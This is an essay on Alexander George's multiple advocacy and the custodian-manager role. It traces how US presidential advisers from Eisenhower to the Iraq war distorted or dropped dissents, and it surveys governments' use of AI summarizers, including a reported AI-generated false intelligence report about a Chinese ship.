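# AI Summarizers as Custodian-Managers of Competing Policy Analyses

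## What are multiple advocacy and its custodian-manager?

Multiple advocacy is a way of organizing advice to a head of government. Advisers who disagree argue their cases before the leader, a designated official keeps the debate balanced, and the leader decides. The American political scientist Alexander George proposed it for the White House in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). He gave the balancing job to the president's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs, now called the national security advisor, and named the job "custodian-manager", or custodian for short.

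Leaders seldom have time to hear every argument, so someone usually condenses the advisers' papers. Governments have started to use AI systems for some of this work, which is part of a job that George designed for a person. He strictly limited what else that person could do.

### How disagreement gets lost

George based his argument on American decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation abroad, including Korea in 1950, Indochina in 1954, the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and Vietnam. Two problems recurred in the cases that went badly.

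One problem is that advisers agree too soon. Sometimes this happens because the first description of a situation leaves room for only one response, a point George took from studies of the American decision to resist North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950. Sometimes the leader causes it. Pfiffner (2005), in *Presidential Decision Making*, contrasts two presidents on Vietnam. Dwight Eisenhower, who decided in 1954 against committing ground troops, wanted people with different viewpoints to debate in front of him. Lyndon Johnson, who escalated in 1965, wanted no more divisions of opinion and thought that people who did not conform to policy should go, according to a memorandum by John McCone, his director of central intelligence.

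The other problem is that advisers disagree but settle the matter among themselves and bring the leader a single recommendation. In a hypothetical case, five agencies estimate the chance that a hostile state will blockade an ally. Four estimate 15, 20, 20 and 25 percent, and the fifth estimates 70. The leader should mobilize if the chance exceeds one in three. If the agencies meet beforehand and average their figures, the leader reads "30 percent" and does not mobilize. If they go with the majority, the leader reads a figure near 20 percent and is more confident in not mobilizing. Either way, the leader never learns that one agency's estimate would justify mobilizing, and cannot ask what that agency has seen.

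George doubted that the obvious remedy, appointing a devil's advocate to attack the prevailing view, worked in government. He cited James Thomson's account of Vietnam policy making, in which the administration "domesticated" its devil's advocates so that it could hear their objections and carry on. Sincere dissent was also risky. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey reportedly argued against bombing North Vietnam in February 1965, and the White House shut him out of its inner councils for some months. Thirty years later, in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), George and Eric Stern judged the device a little more favorably, concluding that it helps somewhat against conformity but is hard to put into practice. Multiple advocacy instead requires several people who actually hold the rival views, each with the means to argue them.

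### A mixed system

In 1972 there were two familiar ways to run the machinery of foreign policy, and George wanted something from each.

Under centralized management, the president's own staff gathers information, analyzes the options and presents them. Richard Nixon's National Security Council staff, under Henry Kissinger, was the example at the time. Such a staff can raise questions with the president that the departments would rather avoid. In a case George takes from the political scientist I. M. Destler, only the Army within the government really wanted biological weapons, yet neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of State would accept the bureaucratic consequences of recommending a change. The White House ordered a study that brought the issue to Nixon, who renounced the weapons. George saw a drawback in that central staffs tend to discourage or neutralize disagreement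 inside the government, even though the leader could learn from it.

The alternative is to let the departments fight over policy, which political scientists call bureaucratic politics. Charles Lindblom had argued, in his theory of "partisan mutual adjustment", that reasonable policy can emerge when many parties adapt to one another's moves with nobody in charge. George objected that the strongest party wins such contests, whether or not it is the best informed, and quoted the defense analyst Henry Rowen to that effect. He also noted that Lindblom himself blamed bargaining "in the wrong place at the wrong time" for some of the worst of American government.

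George called multiple advocacy a "mixed system" because it keeps the rivalry of the bargaining model but puts it under central management. Someone at the center manages the debate without deciding its outcome, making sure that the options have advocates and that the advocates are evenly matched. The leader then chooses among the options.

George had a little experimental evidence that conflict is worth having. Joseph Bower had simulated 58 budgeting committees of three Harvard business students each, some with shared goals and some with differing goals. George concluded that conflict can help a group solve its problem while making it less likely to agree on anything. But Bower's committees decided only by unanimity or majority vote. George suggested that a group whose leader listens and then decides might keep the benefit and avoid the deadlock. This was a conjecture, and students dividing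 up a budget face very different conditions from a cabinet in a crisis.

The system works only under certain conditions. Wilt (2021), in *A Study of Groupthink and Multiple Advocacy in Presidential Foreign Policy Fiascos*, lists the three that George laid down:

- No serious imbalance of resources among the advocates. Resources here include competence, information and staff, and also standing with the president, skill in bargaining, and allies in Congress or the press.
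- The president's own participation, to keep the process in order.
- Enough time for debate and give-and-take.

The time condition causes the most difficulty. George conceded that the short deadlines and stress of an international crisis strain multiple advocacy just when it matters most to examine the options from many sides. A one-page summary is also most tempting during a crisis.

### The custodian's tasks

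George listed the custodian's six tasks in his 1980 book, *Presidential Decisionmaking in Foreign Policy*. Burke (2024) reproduces the list in *The National Security Advisor and Staff*, a guide for incoming White House teams. The blockade example helps show what each task would mean in practice.

1. Balance the resources of the people taking part. If the four agencies with low estimates have large staffs and weekly meetings with the leader, and the fifth has neither, the contest is lopsided before it starts.
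2. Strengthen the weaker advocates. The custodian might lend the fifth agency analysts, or give it more time on the agenda.
3. Bring in new advisers to argue for unpopular options. Perhaps no agency wants to open talks with the hostile state. The custodian finds someone who does, outside the government if necessary.
4. Set up new channels of information, so that the president and the other advisers do not depend on one. Four similar estimates mean much less if all four rest on the same intercepted message.
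5. Arrange for independent evaluation of premises and options when it is needed. Somebody other than the fifth agency should check how it arrived at 70 percent, and somebody other than the majority should check the low figures.
6. Watch the whole process for dangerous malfunctions, and correct them.

Most of this work happens before anybody writes a summary. The way a text presents the advisers' views could partly accomplish only the first two tasks, by giving a weak advocate's case its due space. The others involve finding people, opening channels and commissioning work. Burke regards the list as an ideal and says that no national security advisor, even under Eisenhower, took on all of it. In *Multiple Advocacy* (1972), published the same year as the article, Destler complained that George had defined the role carefully but said very little about how its holder would get the leverage to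 perform it.

### Nine ways the process breaks down

By a malfunction George meant something narrower than a bad decision. A rational decision, in the textbook version, involves a search for information and options, an analysis of them against stated goals, and a choice. A malfunction is a case where the organization fails to reproduce some part of that. He identified nine:

1. The president and the advisers agree too readily on what the problem is and how to respond.
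2. Advisers debate in front of the president, but their positions do not cover the full range of options. A cruder version is the "straw man", an option that officials include only to make their favorite look good.
3. Nobody argues for an unpopular option.
4. Advisers settle their differences without the president's knowledge and present a unanimous recommendation.
5. Advisers agree in private that the president must face a hard decision, and none of them tells the president.
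6. The president depends on a single channel of information.
7. Only the supporters of a plan have examined its key assumptions.
8. An adviser objects to the course that the president prefers, and the president does not ask a qualified group to look into the objection.
9. The president takes comfort in a consensus without finding out how firm it is, how the advisers reached it or whether the evidence justifies it.

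In the autumn of 1950, General Douglas MacArthur was driving his troops north through Korea when Chinese forces appeared on the battlefield. According to Richard Neustadt's 1960 account, senior officials in Washington saw the danger in MacArthur's position, but none of them raised it with President Harry Truman. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, and General J. Lawton Collins, the Army's chief of staff, later disputed parts of this account. George offered an explanation that fits both versions. Officials were alarmed in early November, and Acheson considered whether MacArthur needed new orders but did not act to change them. Then the Chinese broke off contact, and the fear faded as quiet days passed. On November 21, Acheson told his staff that MacArthur's orders should stand until the general had tried his planned offensive. The Chinese launched their all-out attack later that month.

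An accurate summary of the advisers' views on November 21 would have reported cautious optimism, but it would have missed the useful information, which was two weeks old and had never gone into a recommendation. Several of the nine malfunctions similarly leave little or no trace in the documents. An option that nobody argues for produces no documents, and neither does a disagreement that the advisers have already settled.

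George acknowledged that his diagnosis rested on one kind of decision, and he wanted evidence from others. A sound process can also end badly, because unforeseeable events help determine the result. In 2002, he and Stern found that practices associated with multiple advocacy had improved decisions and uncovered avoidable errors. They also found that governments had applied the system unevenly, which makes it hard to evaluate. Eisenhower, for example, is the model president in much of this literature, yet he heard from only a very small circle before approving the U-2 spy flight that the Soviet Union shot down in May 1960. According to Wilt, the National Security Council as a body learned of the program only after the shootdown.

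### What the custodian may not do

George barred the custodian from holding four other roles: policy adviser to the president, public spokesman for existing policies, "watch-dog" of the president's personal power stakes, and implementer of decisions already taken. He thought these roles would conflict with the custodian's job, most clearly in the case of the adviser. A custodian with a favorite option has a motive to give competing options less time or weaker spokesmen, and the supporters of those options know it. The other three roles create less direct pressure. An aide who has defended a policy on television will be reluctant to reopen it. One who protects the president's political standing may screen out an option because it is unpopular at home, before the president can weigh that. An aide who is carrying out a policy would have to pass on reports about whether their own work is succeeding.

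The Eisenhower White House was the model for this restricted job. George quotes a former member of the council's staff, who said that most of Eisenhower's special assistants were the president's agents in running the system rather than experts in foreign affairs. McGeorge Bundy, who held the post under Kennedy and Johnson, was also an adviser, and George noted that this strained his duty to keep the president's options open.

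Later research has loosened the ban. For his 1988 thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Alexander Moens studied four decisions from Jimmy Carter's first two years, when the system came close to George's scheme. Moens points out that the system does not generate options when the advisers all think alike, and that the custodian can then improve matters by joining the debate. He also thought the bans on diplomacy and public speaking were too strict. In his view, the scheme broke down when the custodian disregarded the free flow of information and open participation among the advisers. *The Role of the National Security Advisor and the 2006 Iraq Strategy Review* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about George W. Bush's advisor Stephen Hadley, who promoted his own policy ideas during the review and still acted as an honest broker, to the benefit of the process.

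These few cases, all American, suggest that George went too far in forbidding advice altogether. But an advisor's own view does the least harm when everyone can see that it is his. Scowcroft, who held the post under Gerald Ford and George H. W. Bush, told Burke that colleagues expect the advisor to have views and to present them in a way that "doesn't disadvantage theirs". The advisor's preference is much harder to detect when it affects how he selects and words other people's arguments.

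### The custodian and the honest broker

Hadley's study uses the term "honest broker", which has largely replaced George's "custodian-manager". Pfiffner defines a neutral or honest broker as a staffer who presents the most important policy alternatives to the president neutrally and faithfully represents the views of their advocates. The president can then trust that nobody has slanted the presentation. Pfiffner's broker may also advise the president, as long as the advice does not unfairly undermine the judgment of other staffers.

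The broker is therefore freer than the custodian and has less to do. In the blockade example, a broker would make sure the leader sees all five estimates, including the 70, with the reasoning behind each. A custodian would also ask whether the fifth agency has the people to defend its figure, whether the other four share a source, and whether any option lacks an advocate. Burke places his own working definition between the two. His broker cares about the fair and balanced representation of views and about the quality of the organization and process in which officials deliberate.

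The difference matters for AI because faithfully condensing other people's papers is brokerage, and a system could do that perfectly without doing most of the tasks on George's list.

### What a language model is

The AI systems in question are language models, which are computer programs that predict text. Each contains a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions. Developers run the program on an enormous body of writing, have it predict each token (a whole word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, and adjust the numbers to make the actual next token more probable. They then train it further on sample instructions with good responses, and on ratings of its answers, until it reliably carries out requests.

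To get a summary, an operator gives the model one long text containing an instruction and the source assessments, which are each agency's or adviser's own analysis. The model then writes the briefing, a short text that the leader reads in place of the assessments. To do this, the model calculates how probable each possible next token is, and software picks one, often with some randomness, and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the briefing is complete. Many recent models first generate working notes in the same way. Older summarizing programs often copied whole sentences that scored as important. A language model composes new sentences, so a briefing can omit a claim or keep it but change its meaning.

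The model only partly determines the briefing. Somebody also chooses the assessments and their order, writes the instruction and sets the length. If the documents are too long for the model to process at once, software may select passages from them or summarize them in stages. "Summarizer" therefore means the model together with its instructions and chosen inputs. Changing any of these can change the briefing, and randomness can make two runs on identical inputs differ.

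If a model is told to brief the leader on the five blockade assessments in fifty words, it could list all five figures or say that most agencies think a blockade unlikely. Either is a fair response to the instruction, so unless someone adds a check, the summary may omit the 70 percent estimate. The model also has only the text it receives, so if the agencies agreed on 30 percent before anyone filed a paper, it will report 30 percent.

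## How have human custodians distorted what leaders were told?

People who condense advice for leaders also drop dissents and slant choices, so it is fairer to compare an AI summarizer with their record than with a perfect custodian. The best-documented record is American and runs from the early 1950s to the Iraq war. One administration in that period handled disagreement well, and later ones handled it worse, sometimes on purpose and sometimes by accident.

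### Cutler's rule on dissent

Dwight Eisenhower inherited a weak advisory system from Harry Truman. Departments wrote the National Security Council's papers, nobody senior reconciled them beforehand, and some departments sent drafts straight to the council, where they clashed. During the 1952 transition, Eisenhower asked Robert Cutler, a Boston banker, to design a better system. He then made Cutler the first Special Assistant for National Security Affairs, the post that George later wanted to reserve for a custodian.

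Cutler's main device was the Planning Board, where department officials met weekly to work on papers before the council saw them. They looked for agreement, and where they found none, they had to present the "policy split" to the council. Burke quotes Cutler's plan of March 1953, which gave each member the right to send the council any disagreement with a report "in his own words". In the blockade example, the fifth agency would write its own paragraph defending 70 percent, and the other four could not edit it.

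The departments whose views Cutler and Gray passed on could correct the account after the meeting as well as before it. The staff wrote a "record of action", usually by the next day, and Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's last national security advisor, recalled that departments sometimes filed objections to it.

Several studies suggest that this worked. Burke and Fred Greenstein compared Eisenhower's decision to stay out of Indochina in 1954 with Lyndon Johnson's escalation in 1965, and found honest brokerage in Eisenhower's decision but little in Johnson's. Burke also cites two collections of case studies, one of nineteen and one of ten, covering presidents from Truman to George H. W. Bush. In both, the decisions with the fewest symptoms of bad process came from the Eisenhower years. These studies don't separate the effect of the procedure from that of Eisenhower himself, who had spent his career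 running large staffs and wanted to hear arguments.

Good procedure also did not guarantee good information. In a note to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George concedes that the 1954 debate was unusually vigorous but that no participant had an adequate analysis to argue from. The best study, by the Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, seems to have arrived after Eisenhower had decided.

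A Senate subcommittee under Henry Jackson charged that the Planning Board was slow and tended toward "lowest common denominator" recommendations. If the charge was right, Cutler's rule was not enough, because it protected only dissents that somebody insisted on. When members preferred to settle, the council would see only the compromise. Gray also went beyond the custodian's role in January 1960, when he took on the additional job of chairing the board that oversaw how departments carried out policy, one of the jobs George would have barred him from.

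### Bundy and the custodian as advocate

John F. Kennedy thought this system cumbersome and abolished the Planning Board in 1961. His advisor McGeorge Bundy and Bundy's staff began writing policy themselves. Bundy also took over the regular intelligence briefings that the director of central intelligence had given at Eisenhower's council meetings. Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, later objected that nobody, "as brilliant as he is", could do the work of the intelligence agencies' analysts.

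Scholars disagree about how well Bundy served Kennedy. According to Burke, the secret recordings of the Cuban missile crisis meetings show Bundy mostly giving his own opinions and seldom testing options or drawing out views that nobody else was voicing. Destler and Daalder (2019) credit him with ensuring that Kennedy heard diverse views during the same crisis, and say that cabinet secretaries came to trust him as an honest broker. Both judgments can be right, because an adviser who argues his own view in a room full of other advisers leaves them free to answer him.

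An advisor's conduct is harder to judge when the leader cannot see it. In 1964 Johnson had to decide whether to press America's allies to accept the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews drawn from several member countries. According to one account, Bundy intervened late to protect the president's freedom to choose. Other accounts that George cites describe him as a concealed opponent of the fleet who had waited for the right moment to act. The same memo to the president would be consistent with either explanation.

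On Vietnam, Bundy sometimes declared his preference. *Wednesday January 27 1965 Vietnam memo* (The 60s at 50, 2015) quotes a memo in which he gave Johnson two options, more military force or negotiation. Bundy wrote that he and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, tended to favor more force, and asked that the alternatives "be argued out before you". Apart from the advice, this is close to what George wanted. But Burke finds that other Bundy memos of 1964 and 1965 "tilted the deck" toward the courses Bundy preferred.

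Johnson did receive the opposing case. George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, argued for a negotiated end to the war in a memo that reached the president on July 1, 1965, reproduced in DocsTeach's *"Compromise Solution for South Vietnam" Presented to the President* (1965). Ball warned that no number of troops could assure victory. But in an oral history held by the LBJ Library (1969), Bundy, who managed the debate, placed himself and Secretary of Defense McNamara nearer to Ball's superior, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, than to Ball. Ball was therefore arguing against all three. A check for missing documents would not have caught the problem, which was that the advocates were unequal.

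### Straw men in the option papers

Richard Nixon preferred written documents to meetings. According to the Nixon Foundation's *President Nixon's Transformation of the National Security Council* (2024), he thought Eisenhower had wasted much of his time in long meetings. Under Nixon, Henry Kissinger's staff commissioned written studies that gave the president several options. The studies were meant to prevent departments from agreeing among themselves on a single recommendation, and this worked for biological weapons policy.

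But officials can satisfy a demand for options without offering a real choice. Suppose the staff in the blockade example want a modest naval alert. They give the leader three options: do nothing, order the alert, or bomb the hostile state's ports at once. Few leaders would take the first or the third, so the staff have made the decision.

George called the straw man option a "subterfuge" and cited four people who had reported it. Robert H. Johnson, a former long-serving member of the council's staff, described it in 1969, and John Leacacos (in an article on "Kissinger's apparat"), the diplomat Charles Yost and I. M. Destler followed in 1971 and 1972. George's note doesn't show whether straw men were common or occasional, or who was to blame. The departments that draft a list of options can add straw men as easily as the White House staff who edit it. Either way, the list is the right length,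 and only a reader who knows the subject will notice that two of the three options are there for show.

### Brzezinski and the record of the meeting

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's advisor, first promised to cooperate with the secretaries of state and defense. In *Foreign Policy Under Carter*, Moens (1990) traces his change from broker to advocate through four decisions: the early 1977 proposals for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, the 1977–78 war between Somalia and Ethiopia over the Ogaden region, the opening of full relations with China in 1978, and the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1978–79.

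The structure of Carter's National Security Council helped Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, chaired the committee on diplomacy, defense and international economics. Brzezinski chaired the other, on arms control, intelligence policy and crises, as Mitchell describes in *Negotiating Strategic Arms Limitations*. On those subjects, Brzezinski both ran the debate and argued a position in it. A former member of the council staff, writing for USC Dornsife, recalled that in a dispute with the State or Defense Department, the staff could get to Brzezinski faster than their counterparts could get to their own secretaries.

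Brzezinski also controlled the record. The State Department's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* show him announcing four rules he attributed to Carter. Only the council staff's designated notetaker could take extensive notes, and the staff would keep them on file for review "when required". After a decision, the principals would receive the part of the record that concerned it. Such rules protect secrets, but they also leave one office with the only full account of who said what, whereas Gray's colleagues could read the record and object.

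Moens argued in his thesis on the same four cases that the damage came from restricting information and participation, not from advocacy itself. He wanted the president to insist on hearing about every policy debate among his advisers. Four decisions in one administration cannot settle the matter, but the distinction also fits Bundy's case. Colleagues who know a custodian's opinion can dispute it, but they cannot dispute a memo or notes they never see.

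### The dissents on Iraq's weapons

The American intelligence agencies' 2002 estimate on Iraq allows a more exact comparison because investigators could set its versions side by side. A National Intelligence Estimate gives the agencies' joint judgment on a question and records any dissents. Senators asked for this one in September 2002, shortly before Congress voted on war. Staff at the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates these estimates, finished it in about three weeks, though the work normally takes months.

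The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed with much of the nuclear section. It did not accept that Iraq was clearly rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. It also doubted reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa and the claim that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Its analysts put their objections in two text boxes instead of objecting line by line. One was for the key judgments at the front, and the other, two pages long, was for the body. In the longer box, they called the African uranium claims "highly dubious".

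The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) traces that sentence through the drafts. While formatting the estimate, council staff moved the argument about the tubes into an annex and split INR's long box to match. The sentence on uranium went into the annex too, so in the finished estimate it appeared about 60 pages from the claim it disputed. INR's analysts received the rearranged draft on September 26 and made further edits by September 30, but did not notice the change. Officials from both sides called the move inadvertent.

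Three days after the estimate, the director of central intelligence published a public white paper that left out much more. It was also meant to answer Congress's request for an unclassified version.

| Question | Classified estimate, October 1 | White paper, October 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is Iraq rebuilding its nuclear program? | Yes, "in the view of most agencies"; INR's dissent at the end of the key judgments | Yes, according to "most analysts"; no INR dissent |
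| What are the aluminum tubes for? | Centrifuges, according to most agencies; Energy Department named as disagreeing | Centrifuges, according to "most intelligence specialists"; "some" think conventional weapons |
| Is Iraq seeking uranium in Africa? | Yes; INR's doubt in a distant annex | Neither the claim nor the doubt |
| Are Iraq's new drones for germ warfare? | Probably; Air Force intelligence disagrees in a footnote | Probably, according to "most analysts"; no footnote |

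In the classified version, the word "most" already concealed an even split over the tubes among the four agencies that analyze intelligence from all sources. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency were on one side, and the Energy Department and INR were on the other. The majority also included two agencies that collect intelligence but do not analyze it from all sources. The Energy Department employed the government's nuclear experts, but a reader of the white paper could not know that the "some" who disagreed included them.

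The drafters also removed phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", which turned estimates into statements of fact. They cut an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that they had also removed a box giving the agencies' confidence in each key judgment.

The officials had mostly mundane reasons for these changes. The officer in charge of the white paper did not know which agency's name would appear on it, so he told the drafter to avoid "we", and called this a "non-substantive suggestion". Others said they never described disputes between agencies in public documents, because a target country might learn which cover story would be believable. The committee was not convinced that avoiding "we" explained the missing caveats, since a 1998 white paper had conveyed uncertainty while hardly using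 the word. It concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

Political pressure is another possible explanation for the loss of the dissents. The committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments on Iraq's weapons, but one analyst told it that the estimate started from the assumption that the United States was going to war. Prados points out in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a draft of the white paper existed in July 2002, before anyone had ordered the estimate it supposedly summarized. The drafters began with the public case and later borrowed the estimate's key judgments to strengthen it. Whatever their motive, formatting and house style were enough to remove the dissents.

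The shortest version, a one-page President's Summary given to George W. Bush in early October 2002, seems to have conveyed the disagreement better. Waas (2006), in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq*, reports that it told him most agencies linked the tubes to uranium enrichment, but that INR and the Energy Department thought conventional weapons more likely. Bush read it in front of George Tenet, the director of central intelligence. Waas relied on records and unnamed officials, and the White House refused to release the page. If he is right, cutting more than 90 pages to one did not require dropping this dissent.

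It did not change what Bush said, either. Within a week he cited the tubes in a speech as evidence of a revived nuclear program, without mentioning the disagreement. After the invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had used the tubes only for conventional artillery and that its nuclear program had been dormant for more than a decade.

Condoleezza Rice, who held the custodian's post at the time, said on television on September 8, 2002, that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". According to officials quoted in *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, her staff had learned almost a year earlier that the Energy Department's experts seriously doubted this.

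The uranium claim lasted longer. In October 2002 the CIA asked the White House to remove it from a presidential speech, and Tenet phoned Rice's deputy, Stephen Hadley, to make sure. A similar claim appeared in the January 2003 State of the Union address. Senator Richard Durbin, in comments attached to the Senate report, noted that Hadley had led the clearance of that speech too, and that both Hadley and Tenet had publicly accepted responsibility. Hadley later ran the 2006 review of Iraq strategy as an honest broker. The CIA had also forgotten or ignored INR's objection to the claim. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that the agency left the objection out of an analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration.

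### Does the custodian have enough power?

These cases bear on Destler's complaint that George had said little about where a custodian's power would come from. Destler did not think Cutler's example answered this, because Cutler seemed to have had far less influence than the role would require. He thought an official who could settle matters as the president would wish needed to communicate closely with the president and draw authority from his confidence. Destler preferred to rely on a team under the Secretary of State.

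George published a rejoinder in the same issue of the journal and kept the custodian role in his 1980 book, but none of the six tasks he lists there concerns the custodian's own power. The 1972 article does suggest a reply, which is that a custodian could draw on the president's participation and trust, as the advocates do. Destler would still be mostly right, because the power would come from the president.

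The later record supports Destler's worry and adds another. Bundy, Kissinger and Brzezinski all had their president's trust and used it to argue for policies. Cutler stayed neutral, but Destler could fairly doubt that he could do much more than run the meetings. The trust that lets a custodian strengthen a weak advocate or bring in an outsider also gives him a reason to press his own view. Scowcroft combined trust with neutrality under George H. W. Bush, so it is possible, but the job does not make it likely.

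Burke accepts this in his reassessment. He gives up the full list of tasks for a smaller job and lets the advisor argue for a position only if competing views get a full hearing, participants have a right of appeal, and the others know what the advisor has recommended. ScienceBlog's *Neutrality and the National Security Council adviser* (2005) also reported Burke's earlier warning that visible favoritism drives colleagues to bypass the advisor and take their case straight to the president. Burke's example of advocacy that worked is Anthony Lake's push for a Bosnia settlement in 1995, though the evidence that everybody's views were still represented comes from Lake himself.

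Burke's smaller job for the custodian, passing on other people's views faithfully, is the workable one. Destler was right that George's custodian needs more power than the post supplies, and five decades of advisors have not proved him wrong. Burke's version needs much less. Cutler did it with a rule and Eisenhower's support, and did not have to win any arguments. An AI summarizer has no standing with a president, so this is the only part of the custodian's work it could plausibly take over.

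INR used its right to state its disagreement in its own words. The staff then put those words where few readers would find them, and INR's own analysts missed the change. A rule like Cutler's therefore also needs to have dissenters check both whether their dissent is included and where it appears.

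## How much of the custodian's job does AI already do?

Governments already have tools they could use to pass advisers' views to a leader. Officials in several countries use language models to search, draft and summarize. Two heads of government have consulted chatbots, one by his own account and one according to press reports. But no well-documented case has come to light in which a model condensed rival agencies' assessments into a briefing for a head of government. The evidence for the closest cases ranges from official announcements to anonymous remarks to reporters.

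### What governments have said on the record

In December 2025 the American Defense Department announced GenAI.mil, a platform that offers chatbots to its staff. It began with Google's Gemini, and in August 2026 the department added Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. *AI hallucination of Chinese nuclear components almost led to US military attack* (Orland, 2026) reports that a Pentagon representative told Congress in June that 1.5 million of the department's personnel had used its generative AI tools. The figure doesn't show how many of them use the tools to summarize intelligence and how many use them to edit emails.

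The representative also told Congress that AI helps write the reports that Congress requires. Legislators rely on these reports to see how the military spends public money, so a department with an interest in the outcome is using AI to describe its own record. As of *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026), it was unclear how the Pentagon checked the results for accuracy.

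Intelligence agencies have used these tools for longer. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, describes a Silicon Valley firm that used AI on unclassified data about Chinese fentanyl trafficking and far outdid human-only analysis. By 2024 thousands of American analysts were using Osiris, a CIA system that writes annotated summaries of public and commercially available material and answers follow-up questions. Officials were still wary, and Bajak reports that they compared such a model to a "crazy, drunk friend". Osiris condenses raw material for analysts, whereas the custodian's work starts after the analysts have reached their conclusions and disagreed.

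Diplomats have similar tools. In 2024, the State Department introduced its own chatbot, StateChat, for work such as drafting emails, translating documents and brainstorming policy.

Britain has come closer to giving AI the custodian's job. The government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built a tool called Redbox, named after the red cases in which ministers receive their papers. In January 2025 the government listed summarizing policy and preparing briefings among its uses. Redbox was part of a package of civil service tools called Humphrey, after the official in the television comedy *Yes Minister* who was skilled at controlling what his minister heard.

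Another Humphrey tool, Consult, sorts the public's answers to government consultations into themes. The Scottish Government used it in 2025 on more than 2,000 responses about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, and the British government reported that Consult's results were close to those of officials doing the work by hand. Consult condenses competing opinions, as a custodian's briefing would, but the opinions come from members of the public, who have no secret evidence and don't risk losing standing in the cabinet.

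### Plans and anonymous accounts

Officials' plans for AI go further than its confirmed uses. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI Acceleration Strategy to make the American military "AI-first". The strategy includes AI support for decisions from campaign planning to the execution of strikes, as Schuler (2026) describes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. It would also open data across the services' computer systems to AI, so that one model could draw on many offices' holdings at once. That summer the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech," as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*. Outsiders can learn from such statements what officials want, but very little about what has reached a president's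 desk.

*U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that American forces used Anthropic's tools in a major air attack on Iran, within hours of President Donald Trump's declaration that the government would stop using them. Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the military's Middle East command used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments, among other things. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) cites media reports about Iran and Venezuela.

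An unnamed official also told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Defense Department had integrated a new Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. The official meant this as proof of agility, but it is also a problem for anyone who relies on a summarizer, because four days leave little time to check whether the new model handles minority views as the old one did.

### Leaders who ask a chatbot directly

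A leader can also consult AI directly, without going through the agencies. Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. He would ask what others had done, or whether he should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said that no sensitive information was entered.

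The reports about Trump concern a much bigger decision, and the evidence is weaker. According to press reports, he spent hours in the Oval Office talking to Grok in December 2025, with Musk present. One question was how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. American forces captured Maduro the following month. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes an October 2026 letter to Trump in which two House Democrats repeated the reports, but the letter offers no new evidence that the conversation took place. Without a transcript, it is impossible to judge what Grok's answer contributed to the decision, if anything.

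Neither leader was using the chatbot as a custodian. A custodian carries the advisers' arguments to the leader, while a chatbot that gives its own view is another adviser, the role George most wanted to keep separate from the custodian's. The other advisers also cannot answer it. A State Department specialist who thought Grok was wrong about Venezuelan opinion would first have had to find out that Trump had asked it. The cabinet could not answer McGeorge Bundy's private memos to Lyndon Johnson either, although it at least knew that Bundy was in the White House and had views of his own.

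### The false report about a Chinese ship

The most serious known failure began with a military analyst. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, commanders received an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese vessel in Middle Eastern waters had nuclear weapons parts on board. CNN broke the story in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four people familiar with the episode.

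The analyst worked at Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's commando forces, and had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst asked a chatbot about it. CNN, quoted by Orland, reported that the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications or other signals) held by the government. Its answer misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

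CNN could not tell whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The difference matters because a commercial chatbot should have had no access to secret intercepts unless somebody typed them in, which would have been a security breach as well as an analytical mistake.

The military prepared to intercept the ship. The extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) keeps CNN's count of the sources for each claim. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two, including one of the same people, said military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked into the analyst's report, found that it had been produced with AI, and called off the boarding. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started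 a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

All of this rests on anonymous sources. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment to the news agency AFP, whose report appeared in The Straits Times as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Many outlets ran the story within days, but they were repeating CNN's report, so they don't independently confirm it.

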